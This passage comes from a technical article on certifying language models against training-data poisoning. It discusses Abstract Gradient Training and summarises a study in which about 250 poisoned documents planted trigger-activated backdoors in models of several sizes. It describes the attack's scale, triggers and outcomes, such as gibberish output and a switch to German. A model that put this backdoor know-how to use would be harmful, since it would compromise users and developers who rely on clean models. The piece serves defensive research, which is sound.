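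Memory is another problem. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, but the aggregation step for substitutions also needs the $n$ largest and $n$ smallest gradient limits for every parameter. With 13 billion parameters, a budget of $n = 250$ and 32-bit numbers, these limits alone would take up 26 terabytes.

Language models also use operations that the AGT papers do not cover, such as normalisation, which divides by a measure of how much a layer's values vary. If the range for that measure comes close to zero, the result can become very large.

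Finally, a language model's answer consists of many predictions. Suppose the model always picks the most likely next token, and AGT has a 99% chance of certifying each choice, independently of the others. The chance of certifying a whole 500-token answer would then be only 0.7%. It might be easier to certify a broader property, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request.

### Poisoning with a nearly constant number of documents

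The experiment by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute shows how strong a certificate for language models would have to be. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They repeated each setup with three different numbers of poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

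To measure the attack, they added the trigger phrase to 300 test prompts and calculated how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text.

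Since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, the true threshold could have risen from just above 100 to just under 250 while the data grew 20-fold. The training curves are better evidence for a constant number, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, especially with 500 documents.

In a second experiment, the researchers continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

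The study covers simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that backdoors from this first stage of training would survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

### What a constant number means for AGT

If attackers need a constant number of poisoned documents, AGT seems to benefit from larger batches. With a clipping level of $\kappa$, 250 inserted examples can add at most $0.025\kappa$ to the average gradient in a batch of 10,000, and $0.00025\kappa$ in a batch of a million. If attackers needed a constant share of the data instead, the poisoning budget would have to grow with the batch, and this advantage would disappear.

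However, tighter bounds cannot certify a model that is vulnerable. In the study's training runs, an attack with 250 documents succeeded, so no sound method could certify the output after the trigger against that many. Twenty times as much clean data did not help the models resist the attack, so collecting more data would not fix this. Very large batches might, if the suspicion about training steps is right, because the model would have fewer steps in which to learn the backdoor. But these experiments varied how the poison was distributed, not the batch size.

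AGT's per-batch budget also fits this attacker badly. If 250 documents are spread at random over 142,000 batches, the chance that any batch contains more than two is about 0.01%. A budget of two per batch would then be enough, but interval AGT would allow two poisoned documents in every batch, or 284,000 in total, which is more than 1,000 times as many as the attacker has. The bounds need to use a budget for the whole run, as the solver-based version does.

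Voting among separately trained models can guarantee protection against a set number of poisoned examples across the whole dataset. But protecting against 250 inserted documents would require at least 500 language models, even if they all voted the same way, and each could train on only a small fraction of the text.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic target for AGT, but still a difficult one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, and found that increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They used batches of 32, so one poisoned example makes up 3% of a batch and a pass through 100,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps. AGT would need much larger batches and fewer steps.

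Adapters, small sets of new weights added to a frozen network, would solve the memory problem. With 10 million trainable weights and a budget of 250, the extreme gradient limits would take up about 20 gigabytes. But adapters usually sit throughout the network, so the ranges would start at the first adapter and widen through all the layers after it. Training only a small classifier on the output of a frozen language model avoids this, as in the film-review experiments with GPT-2, but such a classifier can't write text.

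AGT could in principle also cover preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, each pair has its own loss, so the aggregation step would still work. For an attacker, swapping the two answers in a pair would be equivalent to flipping a label. AGT would still have to propagate the ranges through every layer that training updates.
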